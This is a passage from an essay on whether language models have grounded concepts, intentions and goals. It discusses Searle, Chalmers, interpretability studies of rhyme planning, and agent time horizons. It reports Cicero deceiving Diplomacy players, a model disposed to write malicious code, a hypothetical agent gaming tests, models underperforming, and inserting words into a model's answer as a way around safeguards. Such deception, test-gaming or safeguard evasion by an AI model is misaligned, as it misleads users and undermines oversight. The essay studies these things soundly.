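Fodor replied that Searle had considered only one way of connecting symbols to things, through a man in the robot's head, and that it was no surprise if this was the wrong way. Searle answered that outside causes alone never give symbols content, however they are arranged. Causal theorists disagree, and the man's ignorance does little to settle the dispute. The question is whether the robot has states that are about the bin, not whether one of its parts knows that it does. A person can know which side is left even though their neurons don't.

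Searle answered this kind of objection in the original case by saying that the man could memorise all the rules and do every calculation in his head, leaving no larger system to do the understanding. Harnad pointed out in 1989 that this reply fails for a robot that senses things, because turning light into signals is a physical process, which the man can't memorise. He would still need the camera, and if he used his own eyes instead, he would see the bin.

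Searle is right that a camera isn't enough for original intentionality. A phone also turns light from a dog into numbers, and those numbers have only derived intentionality. The robot differs from the phone in how it uses such numbers. On causal and teleosemantic theories, that difference could be enough for content. But it wouldn't be if all content comes from consciousness, because having a camera and a gripper isn't evidence that the robot experiences anything.

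### How much does a flower smell?

If sensory input improves a model's concepts, the improvement might show in concepts that people learn largely through their senses. Xu, Peng and colleagues tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), using existing ratings of about 4,400 English words from surveys of 829 and 3,500 people. Seven of the rating scales covered qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six covered how much people experience what the word refers to through each sense, including sensations from inside the body. Five covered movements of body parts such as the hands or feet.

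The researchers gave almost the same instructions to four models from 2023: GPT-3.5 and PaLM, trained on text, and GPT-4 and Gemini, trained on text and images. As a standard, they calculated how well individual people agreed with each other. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven general scales, they found no evidence that the models did worse than this standard. The same was true in 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six involved GPT-4.

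They also compared how each model arranged the words relative to each other. Pasta and roses both smell, but people place pasta nearer to noodles than to roses when they consider all the senses together. The OpenAI models' similarity to people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the general scales, but about 0.21 lower for movement. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both.

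An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports correlations for individual scales, where 1 means that the model ranked the words exactly as people did. The correlation rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4 on how much people experience things by sight, and from 0.26 to 0.91 on how easy things are to imagine. It rose less for movements of the feet and legs, from 0.38 to 0.58. In the published study, the strength of a scale's connection with vision explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and about 26% in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

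This pattern suggests that images helped, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and OpenAI did not publish the details. Xu and colleagues also mention that DeepSeek-V3, a later model that takes only text, performed about as well as GPT-4, which counts against their explanation. Better training on text may therefore achieve much of what they attribute to images. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites another study in which training models on some of the human ratings substantially improved their performance, again without adding a new kind of sensory input. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, raise the underlying problem that language may already contain so much sensory information that the two sources are hard to separate.

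Another difficulty is that the ratings are about human experience, not the model's own. When the researchers asked how far the model experienced a thing through its senses, it replied that it had no biological body, so they asked how far *human beings* experience it. A woman born without a sense of smell could learn that people give "rose" a high rating for smell, and so get a perfect score without knowing what roses smell like. She could also get a low score and still refer to roses when she used the word "rose".

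Newer models still differ from people on another task, listing the properties of abstract concepts. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people had done this, and found a large and consistent gap between people and 21 language models. It also found features inside Google's Gemma models that relate to the senses, internal bodily states and social life, so these models may represent such aspects of a concept without mentioning them as people would.

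In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Ellie Pavlick argues that if nobody can measure a difference between the concepts of grounded and ungrounded models, there is little basis for claiming that grounding affects how well the models explain human behaviour. This standard is sensible for psychology but less suitable for reference, which may depend on things outside the model that tests of its answers would not detect.

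### Thinking without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) opposes the argument that language models can't genuinely think because they lack senses and genuine thought requires them. He mainly rejects the claim that thought requires senses, and does so by imagining a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images.

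Chalmers takes his historical model from the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs not touching each other. The man would still affirm that he exists. He has senses but isn't using them, so Chalmers describes a purer case, a machine with no senses that begins with arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Such a machine seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless something shows otherwise.

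Chalmers then looks for something that would rule it out. On one theory, all concepts consist partly of sensory representations, but this is much more plausible for "red" than for "two". He says, similarly, that theories tying thought to the environment, the body or action are plausible for some thoughts but implausible as accounts of all thought. He admits that these quick arguments are far from conclusive.

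A pure thinker could think about numbers, causes and itself, and it could form abstract scientific hypotheses, but it could not fully grasp "red". It also could not think about Barack Obama in particular, because nothing would connect it to him. Chalmers therefore considers a thinker that also receives messages in language, such as "Obama is from Hawaii". This thinker can begin to think about Obama because a chain of speakers, like the one Kripke described, connects it to him. It would still only partly grasp "red" and walking, and perhaps space.

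To show how much reference depends on surroundings, Chalmers imagines two physically identical thinkers of this kind, one on Earth and the other on a planet where people use "water" for a different substance. Their uses of "water" would refer to different liquids, although no test of their processing or answers could tell the two thinkers apart.

*Language writ large* takes the opposite view, that people need sensorimotor grounding to connect words with things and to combine words into true or false statements. Someone who accepts this could deny that Chalmers's machine is thinking even about arithmetic, but they would have to explain what the senses contribute to "two plus two is four", which is hard. Chalmers has a good case that lacking senses does not rule out all thought, though he doesn't claim to have shown that any language model thinks.

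He also doesn't expect senses to make a powerful model much better at answering questions. He notes that versions of GPT-4 with and without images performed about equally well on standardised tests such as law exams. If someone described every training image in enough detail, a text-only model could in principle learn the same information.

This raises a puzzle that recalls Searle's point about symbols. Reading and seeing are very different in people, but a model receives both text and images as sequences of binary numbers and processes them in similar ways. So why should processing an image give a model a sensory concept if processing an exact description of the image does not? Chalmers considers three answers: neither kind of model can have sensory concepts; both can, if the text-only model receives suitable descriptions; or only the image-trained model can, because images and text play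 different roles inside it. He leans tentatively towards the second.

For a robot, the format of the input may matter less than whether it comes from the present scene. Chalmers says that his language-using thinker could not think "that one" about something in front of it, and could only borrow the thought from a speaker who saw the thing. Suppose two identical red blocks lie on a table. No description of their colour or shape singles out either of them, but a robot reaching for one has to keep track of that block as its arm moves and the view changes. A years-old description of some other table would not help it do this, but a continuous stream of text giving the blocks' current positions might work as well as camera images, which would fit Chalmers's second answer.

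## Plans formed before the words: Cicero's messages and Claude's rhymes

A model whose states are about dogs or blocks might still have no purpose in writing about them. Someone who asks a neighbour to feed her cat wants the cat fed and chooses her words to make that happen. Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models lack this kind of communicative intent and "have nothing to say", because training rewards them for predicting words accurately, not for using words to achieve goals in the world. Shanahan argued that a simple question-answering system doesn't know that a person asked the question or that anyone will read the answer, so it can't be trying to tell that person anything. In his view, nothing about the internal mechanisms of a sequence predictor could change this, but he allowed that some larger system built on a language model might one day deserve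 to be described as having intentions.

Base models fit this description well. A base model will continue a ransom note as easily as a love letter, and we don't suppose that it wants the ransom. But to predict the rest of the note, the network may need an internal state that forms before the words and shapes them, as the writer's aim would.

### Other people's intentions

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that language models do have such states, but that the intentions they represent belong to the authors they imitate. He uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's framework, in which an agent forms intentions based on its beliefs and desires. Training text records only the resulting words. But an author's aims affect a whole document, so a network that infers from the opening what kind of person is writing will predict the rest more accurately.

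Andreas tested this with an imaginary encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each containing ten statements. A third of the authors believe one list of statements, a third believe a different list, and a third believe everything on both, even the contradictions. He trained a small network on the articles without telling it who wrote them. Suppose the lists are equally long and don't overlap. An author who believes both has a 1 in 32 chance of writing five statements in a row from the first list, so after five such statements the odds are 32 to 1 that the author believes only that list. The network learned to make this kind of inference. A linear probe identified the type of author from the activations at the fifth token 98% of the time. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, it wrote as such an author would 89% of the time.

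But the network contradicts itself from one article to the next, and it has no view of its own about which list is true. Andreas concludes that it is clearly not an agent with communicative intent.

He also cites work by Alec Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single neuron came to track whether a review was favourable, with 92% accuracy, and fixing it at its highest or lowest value made the network write praise or complaints. Andreas says this neuron represents the reviewer's intention to express an attitude. But it could represent the attitude itself, or the likelihood that words like "great" will follow, since the three go together in reviews.

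Representing someone's intention, even clearly, is different from having it. A novelist who writes a blackmailer's letter represents the blackmailer's aims without sharing them. But she also has aims of her own, such as finishing the chapter, and Andreas's account describes no equivalent in a base model. He suggests that a language model could be one part of a system that communicates intentionally. Meta had built roughly this kind of system by 2022.

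### Asking for support into Bulgaria

Meta's system Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory. Before each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, and then all reveal their orders at once. A unit can support another player's attack, so players need allies, but they don't have to keep their promises. A planning program chooses Cicero's moves, and a language model with 2.7 billion weights writes its messages (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

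In one example, Cicero is playing Italy, and Austria has just offered to cooperate and asked for help in taking Bohemia. The planner predicts what the other players will do and chooses Cicero's best move. It also selects the plausible Austrian move that would help Cicero most. The plan is for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with Austria's support. The language model receives this plan as a list of orders, along with the conversation and the state of the board, and writes "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

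Filters then check the message. One rejects messages that make the planned moves less likely, and another rejects those that would lower Cicero's expected result, for instance by revealing an attack to its victim. Austria agrees and says its unit in Serbia will give the support. Cicero recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message and plays the latest version when the turn ends.

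The planner has no separate lie detector for judging promises. It starts from τ, the probabilities that a model trained to imitate people gives to each possible action after reading the conversation. It then assumes that every player wants a good result but will not stray far from human habits, so that each maximises

U = u(π) − λ KL(π ‖ τ)

Here π is the player's own set of probabilities, u is the expected value of playing that way, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from τ. Training on human feedback uses a penalty of the same form. Suppose England has promised to withdraw, and the imitation model gives a 60% chance of withdrawal and a 40% chance of attack. If the expected value of attacking is 0.1 higher for England than that of withdrawing, and λ is 0.1, the predicted chance of an attack rises to 64%, with the other players' moves held fixed.

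The language model had to learn to write messages based on a plan, but the messages from human games weren't labeled with the players' plans. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained another model to predict two players' moves from their conversation, using only cases where the players seemed to have told the truth. For each message in their data, this model predicted what the sender and recipient would do if the conversation ended there. They called that prediction the message's intent. On a small test set, the intent matched the message's content 97% of the time.

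Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score of 25.8% was more than double the 12.4% of its 82 opponents, and no message during the games indicated that anyone thought it was a machine. The plans improved the messages. In 126 test situations, experts judged 93% of messages consistent with the planned moves when the language model had the plan, compared with 83% when it had the board but no plan.

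### Honest by design, with exceptions

Bakhtin and colleagues designed Cicero to be largely honest by basing each message on the move it currently planned to make. It could still break its promises, because its plan could change after the next message and because its planned moves for later turns came from a model that imitates human players, who often lie in Diplomacy.

Peter Park and colleagues argued in a 2023 survey of deception by AI systems that Cicero did deceive players. In one game, it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised England protection there, and then told Germany it was ready to attack. In another, after a technical fault took it offline for ten minutes, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. That excuse did not correspond to any move in the game. The language model presumably wrote it because people write such things, so the critics' description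 of a system with nothing to say still fits this message.

Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen further games, with more than 200 hours of human play. They found that Cicero consistently outplayed people but was poor at deception and persuasion. Much of its success may have come from tactics, so its league scores are weak evidence that it communicated well.

Leventov thought that communicative intent had arguably already appeared in Cicero. The request about Bulgaria is a good example because the message depended on a plan that included what the hearer would do, and a different plan would have produced a different message. The plan depended on predictions that changed with the conversation. When Cicero, as France, offered England a truce and England accepted, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would withdraw and moved its fleet away. When England's reply was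 hostile, Cicero put the chance that England would attack at about 90% and attacked.

Cicero's planner came up with the plan to take Bulgaria in that game. Nobody at Meta intended it, so the plan isn't a copy of an engineer's intention, even though Cicero's designers built the slot for intents, decided what could go in it and trained the language model to follow it. Because of this design, Cicero shows that a system containing a language model can choose words for their expected effect on a hearer, but not that a language model could develop this ability by itself.

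Cicero's intents also fall short of Grice's analysis, which requires a speaker to want her hearers to recognise her intention. Cicero represented what Austria would probably do after a message, but its intents did not represent why Austria thought Cicero was writing. The intents covered only moves, so Cicero could not plan to ask a question, explain itself or reveal a secret at the right moment. Bakhtin and colleagues add that Cicero didn't consider how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

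### A rabbit at the line break

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported finding plans in a model that had no such slot. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have improvised the line and looked for a rhyme only at the last word. But features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. (A feature here is a pattern of activity that the researchers had linked to a concept, using a second network trained to imitate the first in a more readable form.)

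When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed too, because "like a starving" leads up to an animal. In 25 randomly chosen poems, inserting an unrelated word, either "green" or "rabbit", made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated, perhaps because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

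Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment, because Claude's weights are not public. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, therefore used a simpler method on 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. To redirect a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", they calculated

s = 1.5 × (average activations for lines ending like "pain" − average for lines ending like "sick")

and added s at one position near the end of the first line. This reliably changed the rhyme, and most models reached the new rhyme about as often as they normally reached the correct one. After a first line ending in "wing", for example, one model would have written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the rhyme redirected, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

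Maar and colleagues also tested whether the earlier words in a line prepared for its rhyme. They took second lines such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed the last word and the whole first line, and had the model supply an ending. It produced the original rhyme more often than chance, even though it no longer had a first line to rhyme with. This kind of planning appeared even in the smallest models, and was stronger in larger models and after further training on instructions.

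These results are weaker evidence than the carrot couplet that a model has chosen a word in advance. In most of the models, the edit had a pronounced effect only at the last word of the first line, where the activations must represent how that word sounds. The edit may just have made the model treat "sick" as if it sounded like "pain", which would change the rhyme even if the model had not yet chosen a word. In the carrot couplet, the state at the line break represented "rabbit" in particular. Maar and colleagues' experiments with questions are more helpful. Editing a model's state at the end of a question changed its answer from, for instance, "an eye" to "a heart", and the proportions of "a" and "an" shifted to match. A model must already favour a noun before it can choose the right article.

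Learning to predict the next word can produce states like these because the network reuses earlier calculations when it predicts later words. Human poets plan their rhymes, so an early guess at the rhyme helps the network predict the middle of the line. During pretraining, however, the state for "rabbit" is only a forecast. If the poet actually wrote "habit", training corrects the network to fit the poem, just as the detective in Anscombe's example would correct his list to fit the customer's basket. When the model writes its own poem, there is no poet's line that could prove the forecast wrong, and the line has to match the state, as the basket has to match the customer's list.

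This change of role answers the argument that a system trained only to predict cannot plan, but it doesn't yet make the state an intention. If an experimenter replaced "like a starving" with words that led to a different ending, a forecaster would revise her guess, while a poet who intended to write "rabbit" would look for a way back to it.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

People can usually tell whether they meant to say something. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models can too. He gave a model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word came to mind. He then wrote the model's reply himself, using a random word such as "bread", and asked the model whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Models typically replied that it was an accident.

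Lindsey then changed the model's activations on the original sentence, which came before the answer. He took its activations when it was asked to talk about bread, subtracted the average for other words, and added the result. In successful trials, the model said it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason the word had come to mind. Across 50 random pairs of sentences and words, this made models disown the inserted word less often. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, and smaller in many others.

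He compared these results with trials that used no added pattern or the pattern for an unrelated word. Adding the "bread" pattern only at the later question, after the answer, had no similar effect, so the pattern's presence during the question was not enough to make the model agree. He also had the model repeat the sentence to check that the edit had not overwritten the text.

The experiment suggests that models consult some trace of their earlier processing when they judge what they meant, but that trace need not record what they were about to say. Adding "bread" to a sentence about a painting may make the sentence seem to be about bread, which would make "bread" a reasonable answer to the original question. A model could then conclude that it meant "bread" by working out afresh what it would have said.

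Even if the trace records what the model was going to say, Lindsey's simplest explanation treats it only as a prediction. A model may have a mechanism that compares each word in its answer with its earlier predictions. This would help it notice words that users have inserted into its answer, a common way of getting round a chatbot's safeguards. Predicting a word is different from intending it. For example, a woman who keeps calling her new manager by the old one's name may fully expect to do it again, even though she doesn't intend to.

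Models' ability to report on their internal states is also unreliable. In a separate experiment, Lindsey added patterns representing concepts to a model's internal activity and asked whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the thought and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. The released models never falsely claimed to detect one in 100 trials without an added pattern.

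### Words a model is ready to say

Rhymes and inserted words are special cases, and researchers have since found a more general way of reading what a model is disposed to say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) calculates how a small change in the activations h at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same position and at all later ones, and averages the result over a thousand prompts:

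J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

lens(h) = softmax(W norm(Jh))

The norm function rescales the network's final activations, and the matrix W then turns them into scores for tokens. The result is a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over many prompts picks out concepts the model could mention if they became relevant, not just the word it is about to output.

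While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for instance, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic reports that once "France" is active in this way, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers prevented Claude from using these representations, it still conversed normally but struggled with more complex reasoning. They compare this to a neuroscience theory that people can report information and reason with it once the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

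Critics who hold that a model has nothing to say now have to explain the concepts that it is ready to mention, uses in reasoning and may never print. But the lens gives a list of words, which leaves out much of what makes a state an intention. In a model disposed to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick". Those words fit an intention to trick the user, but they would also fit a suspicion that the user was playing a trick, or a memory of a story about one. These states can share a subject but differ in their role. The lens also mainly finds concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it doesn't show who is tricking whom.

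In a further experiment, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in uninterrupted conversations, although they had not trained it on that behaviour. Representations of words such as "honest" became active in those conversations, and removing them largely undid the improvement. This is some evidence that what the model was disposed to say about its conduct affected its conduct, as a person's resolutions sometimes do.

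### What an intention would add

On Bratman's account, an intention differs from a desire partly because it settles a question. A man who has decided to take the early train stops comparing timetables, sets an alarm and turns down a late dinner. He can still change his mind, but he needs a reason to reopen the matter. Cicero reopens the matter after every message. For its final move it chooses the action a with the highest value of

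u(a) + 0.003 log τ(a)

where τ(a) is the probability that the imitation model gives to that action after the conversation. If the conversation makes one move ten times as likely as another, the likelier move gains only about 0.007, and any alternative worth more than that replaces it. Cicero keeps to a plan while the plan remains the best available, and having adopted it counts for almost nothing. Claude's rhyme word lasts for a line, and the edits do not show whether the model would defend it against interference, let alone hold a goal over hours of work.

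Intentions also depend on beliefs and desires. Cicero's plans meet this condition well, because they change when its predictions about England change, and the value it tries to increase is explicit. Claude's rhyme plans meet it less well. When researchers inserted "green" as the planned word, Claude wrote a line that led smoothly to "green" and spoiled the couplet. A poet who wanted a rhyme and noticed where her line was going would have a reason to change it. The comparison is slightly unfair, since an electrode in her brain might make a poet do the same, but it suggests that the planned word can control the line without being checked against the goal of rhyming.

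The experiments show control over conduct best, because editing a state changed what the model wrote. But the plan in the rhymes concerns only words, not what a reader should think, so even if it counts as an intention, it isn't a communicative one. To answer Shanahan, researchers would need to find a state that represents what the user believes and show that it guides the model's choice of words. Suppose a user writes that she is flying to Sydney to see Australia's parliament, and the model explains that parliament sits in Canberra. Researchers could edit the model's state so that it represented her as already knowing this. If the model then dropped the explanation, but still answered "Canberra" when asked for the capital, it would have given the explanation because she seemed not to know where parliament sits.

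## Agents that pursue tasks over hours

The rhyme Claude planned governed only one line of verse, whereas someone repairing a program has to keep one aim through hundreds of small decisions and return to it when something goes wrong. Developers now sell language models for this kind of work as part of LLM-based agents, programs in which a model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Such agents are especially important to interpretationists, who judge a system by whether attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts what it does. Hours of work give them much more behavior to test those predictions against than a single reply does.

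### The library fine

On its own, a model keeps only the text so far from one moment to the next. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) compares it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on his own notes and photographs. Developers make a model more like an agent by giving it an external memory and tools, prompting it to plan and review its work, and sometimes having several models work together.

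Suppose a library charges 20p for each day a book is late, but its lending program also fines people who return a book on the day it is due. A librarian asks a coding agent to correct this and make sure that all the tests pass. The program around the model, often called a scaffold, gives the model her request and a list of tools for searching, reading and editing files and for running commands. The work might then go like this:

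1. The model writes a command that searches the files for "fine". The scaffold runs it and adds the results to the model's input.
2. The model asks to read one of the files. A line in it counts the days from the due date to the return date and adds one.
3. The model writes a short plan and an edit that removes the extra day.
4. The model runs the tests. Of 42 tests, 41 pass and one fails, because a reminder letter for a book three days late now quotes a fine of 40p when it should be 60p.
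5. The model searches again and finds that the program for the letters subtracts a day, to cancel the one that the other file used to add. It removes the subtraction, and all 42 tests pass.
6. The model writes a summary for the librarian and stops.

The model's weights don't change during the task, so everything it learns about the library's program is in its input. If the input gets too long, the scaffold can have the model save notes to a file and continue from those.

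### Twelve hours of a person's work

The research organisation METR measures how long a task agents can manage. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve of this form:

p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time. If h is 320 minutes and b is 1, the agent succeeds at 80% of tasks that take people 80 minutes.

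METR measures an agent's time horizon by how long a person would need for the tasks, which may be very different from how long the agent takes. In "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026), METR reported horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It calculated that horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates were about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

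Long tasks are hard for agents because mistakes build up when nobody catches them. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine an agent that carries out a cake recipe with 98% accuracy and still ends up with eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If every step has a 2% chance of ruining a task, the chance of getting through 34 steps is 0.98^34, or about 50%. For 200 steps it is about 2%. An agent that often completes tasks of that length must either make far fewer mistakes or repair the ones it makes, as the library agent did with the letters. We can't tell which from METR's horizons, but we could from a record of the agent's steps. Frequent repairs would support attributing a goal to the agent, because a repair brings the work back towards a particular result.

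### What "it wants the tests to pass" predicts

Dennett held that we can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up, from what its designers built it to do, or from the beliefs and desires it ought to have. Freire and colleagues recall his example of a chess program, whose next move is often easier to predict by assuming it wants to protect its queen than by examining how it works. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* (2024) adds that attributing beliefs and desires to a hammer tells us nothing new, since its design already explains what it does.

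So for the library agent, "it wants the tests to pass" has to predict more than a plainer description, such as "it learned from programmers' text, and reinforcement learning rewarded it when tests passed". For most of the work, the two descriptions predict the agent's behavior equally well. Programmers usually run the tests after an edit, so anyone who knows about the training text would expect the agent to do the same.

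Attributing a desire to the agent is more useful when something blocks the usual step. Suppose the program that runs the tests is missing from the librarian's computer. If the agent wants the tests to pass, we can expect it to install the program, find another way to run the tests or ask for help, and then go back to the fines. The description of its training predicts this only if we add that the agent learned to do whatever gets tests to pass, even in unfamiliar circumstances, which is very close to saying that it wants them to pass.

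Explaining an agent's actions by what it wants also requires attributing beliefs to it. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker's view that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Suppose an old note in the library's files gives the wrong folder for the tests, one that contains last year's. An agent that reads the note may run last year's tests, see them pass and report success. This does nothing to get the current tests to pass, but it makes sense if the agent wants them to pass and believes the note. If the agent then reads a corrected note and goes to the right folder, attributing the belief explains both the mistake and the recovery.

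The same method can help identify the desire. Suppose one of the tests wrongly requires a fine on the due date. An agent that wants the fines to be correct will leave the correct program unchanged and report the faulty test, whereas one that only wants the tests to pass will bring back the unfair fine. Investigators who examined unauthorised conduct by agents in 2026 explained it partly by what the agents were trying to find out.

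Two commenters on *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* raised difficulties. One wrote that language models still had "shocking gaps" in understanding, where attributing beliefs to them stops being useful. Another pointed out that people say a thermostat wants to keep a room at the right temperature without expecting it to make long-term plans. We expect different things of a thermostat and a person when we say that each "wants" something, and we have to learn from experience which of those expectations suit an agent. For example, the library agent may want the tests to pass without being proud when they do.

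### From answering a question to having goals

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that ordinary conversation is already enough to show that language models have minds. They start from the observation that if someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They then add several connections between mental states:

- Anything that reliably gives correct answers to a variety of questions on a topic knows things about it.
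- Anything that knows things also believes them.
- Answering is an action, and anything that acts has intentions.
- Anything with intentions has the goal of carrying them out.

Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and plans. They treat answering questions as strong evidence of a mind, not as what having a mind consists in. Similarly, if we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we have good reason to think he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent. They argue that the Chinese room and octopus thought experiments show, at most, that the evidence for a mind could be misleading, which we already knew. They also deny that a model's blunders show it has no mind, because children make bizarre mistakes too.

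A satnav is a problem for this chain of connections. It reliably gives correct answers about how to get places, but few people would infer that it has beliefs and goals. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a satnav doesn't understand the question, but their argument would then depend on whether we can tell that ChatGPT does.

Cappelen and Dever defend people's ability to recognize minds by pointing out how rarely people mistake something without a mind for something with one, or the reverse. But people acquired this record in a world where only other people could hold a conversation. Models show the same outward signs for a different reason, which is that they were trained on human text, so the record may not carry over to them. Freire and colleagues add that people describe pursuit, conflict and fear when they watch simple shapes move in an animation, and that users credited the early chatbot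 ELIZA with understanding. Cappelen and Dever answer that the impression soon disappears with ELIZA but lasts with current models. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance might only strengthen the illusion.

That is possible, but if we accepted that reply to every improvement, behaviour could never be evidence of a mind. Agents help here because their success depends less on the impression they make. A sympathetic reader may see more understanding in a chatbot's reply than there is, but whether an agent's program runs doesn't depend on the reader's judgement.

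### One agent or many?

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious than Cappelen and Dever, and find the evidence about models' dispositions to act suggestive but inconclusive. They don't think it matters that a model may be able to act only by writing, since we would readily attribute beliefs and desires to a person with the same limitation.

They also cite experiments by Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues in which one player proposes how to share some money and the other accepts or refuses. An earlier version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had already played the responder. This shows that the model adjusted to its experience, but it is weak evidence that it planned. Coding agents provide much better evidence, because they divide a task into smaller ones, write a plan, follow it and try again when it fails.

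An agent could have desires even if its goals come from its user, though Goldstein and Levinstein give this as one of their remaining reasons for doubt. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) makes the same observation about driverless cars, whose passengers choose the destination. A taxi driver wants to reach the destination even though her passengers chose it. She has her own reason for adopting the goal, the fare, whereas the library agent adopts the librarian's goal because its training disposed it to do what users ask. This is a difference in where the desire comes from, and it doesn't show that the agent has none.

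Many agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones, which is another reason to doubt that they have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a related argument based on the work of Grace Helton, who holds that a belief must be something its holder can change in response to strong evidence. A model's weights don't change after training, so it might seem to have no beliefs. They answer that a model can change its mind within a session, as the library agent would when it finds out about the letters. People also forget things, and we don't conclude that they never believed them.

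They think instability may be the most serious problem. A small change in a prompt's wording can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to see its behaviour as serving a single goal. They suggest two possible replies. Each session may produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Alternatively, a single desire, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the outputs, in which case the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe.

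The idea of separate agents fits the library example, provided that the desire is stable within the session. If a slightly different error message made the agent forget the fines and start tidying the files, there would be no lasting desire to attribute. The idea of a single desire is harder to test, because nearly anything a chatbot writes might please someone. It is informative only if it predicts what the model will do when pleasing the user conflicts with doing the task, for instance when the user is fond of code that makes the tests fail.

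### Measuring goals and preferences

Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure of goal-directedness in 2024 that resembles Dennett's test. They ask how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a series of choices among n actions, the improvement is

sum of [log p(action | goal) − log(1/n)]

Here p(action | goal) is higher for actions that serve the goal better, and the researchers adjust how much higher to fit the system's behaviour. Suppose an agent makes ten choices, each among four actions, only one of which helps the tests pass. If it takes the helpful action nine times, the best-fitting prediction gives that action a probability of 0.9, and the total improvement is about 9.5. The improvement is zero for an agent that takes every action equally often.

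However, random guessing is easy to beat, and a simple script that always runs the tests after an edit might also score well. To apply Dennett's test, we would have to compare how well the goal and the best plain description of the system predict its actions in situations where the two predictions differ.

In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues studied whether models make full use of their abilities when pursuing a goal they have been given. The tasks required gathering information, mental effort and carrying out a plan. The researchers tested each model on the parts of a task separately to estimate how well it could do on the whole task, and most models did worse than the estimate. How fully a model used its abilities was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts meant to motivate it had only a moderate effect. People who want something can also pursue it half-heartedly, so the shortfall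 doesn't show that the models lacked the goal. The consistency across tasks is some evidence of a stable disposition.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues examined models' preferences in the same year by having them choose between pairs of outcomes. They fitted the choices with the formula

p(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Mazeika and colleagues used a formula to predict how often a model would choose one outcome over another. It gives each outcome an average value to the model and a variance, then uses the cumulative normal distribution to calculate the probability of each choice. If outcome A's average is 1 higher than outcome B's and both variances are 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose A about 84% of the time. The formula can't fit circular preferences, such as those of someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. Larger models had fewer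 circular preferences, and the formula fitted their choices better. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent systems of values emerge as models grow.

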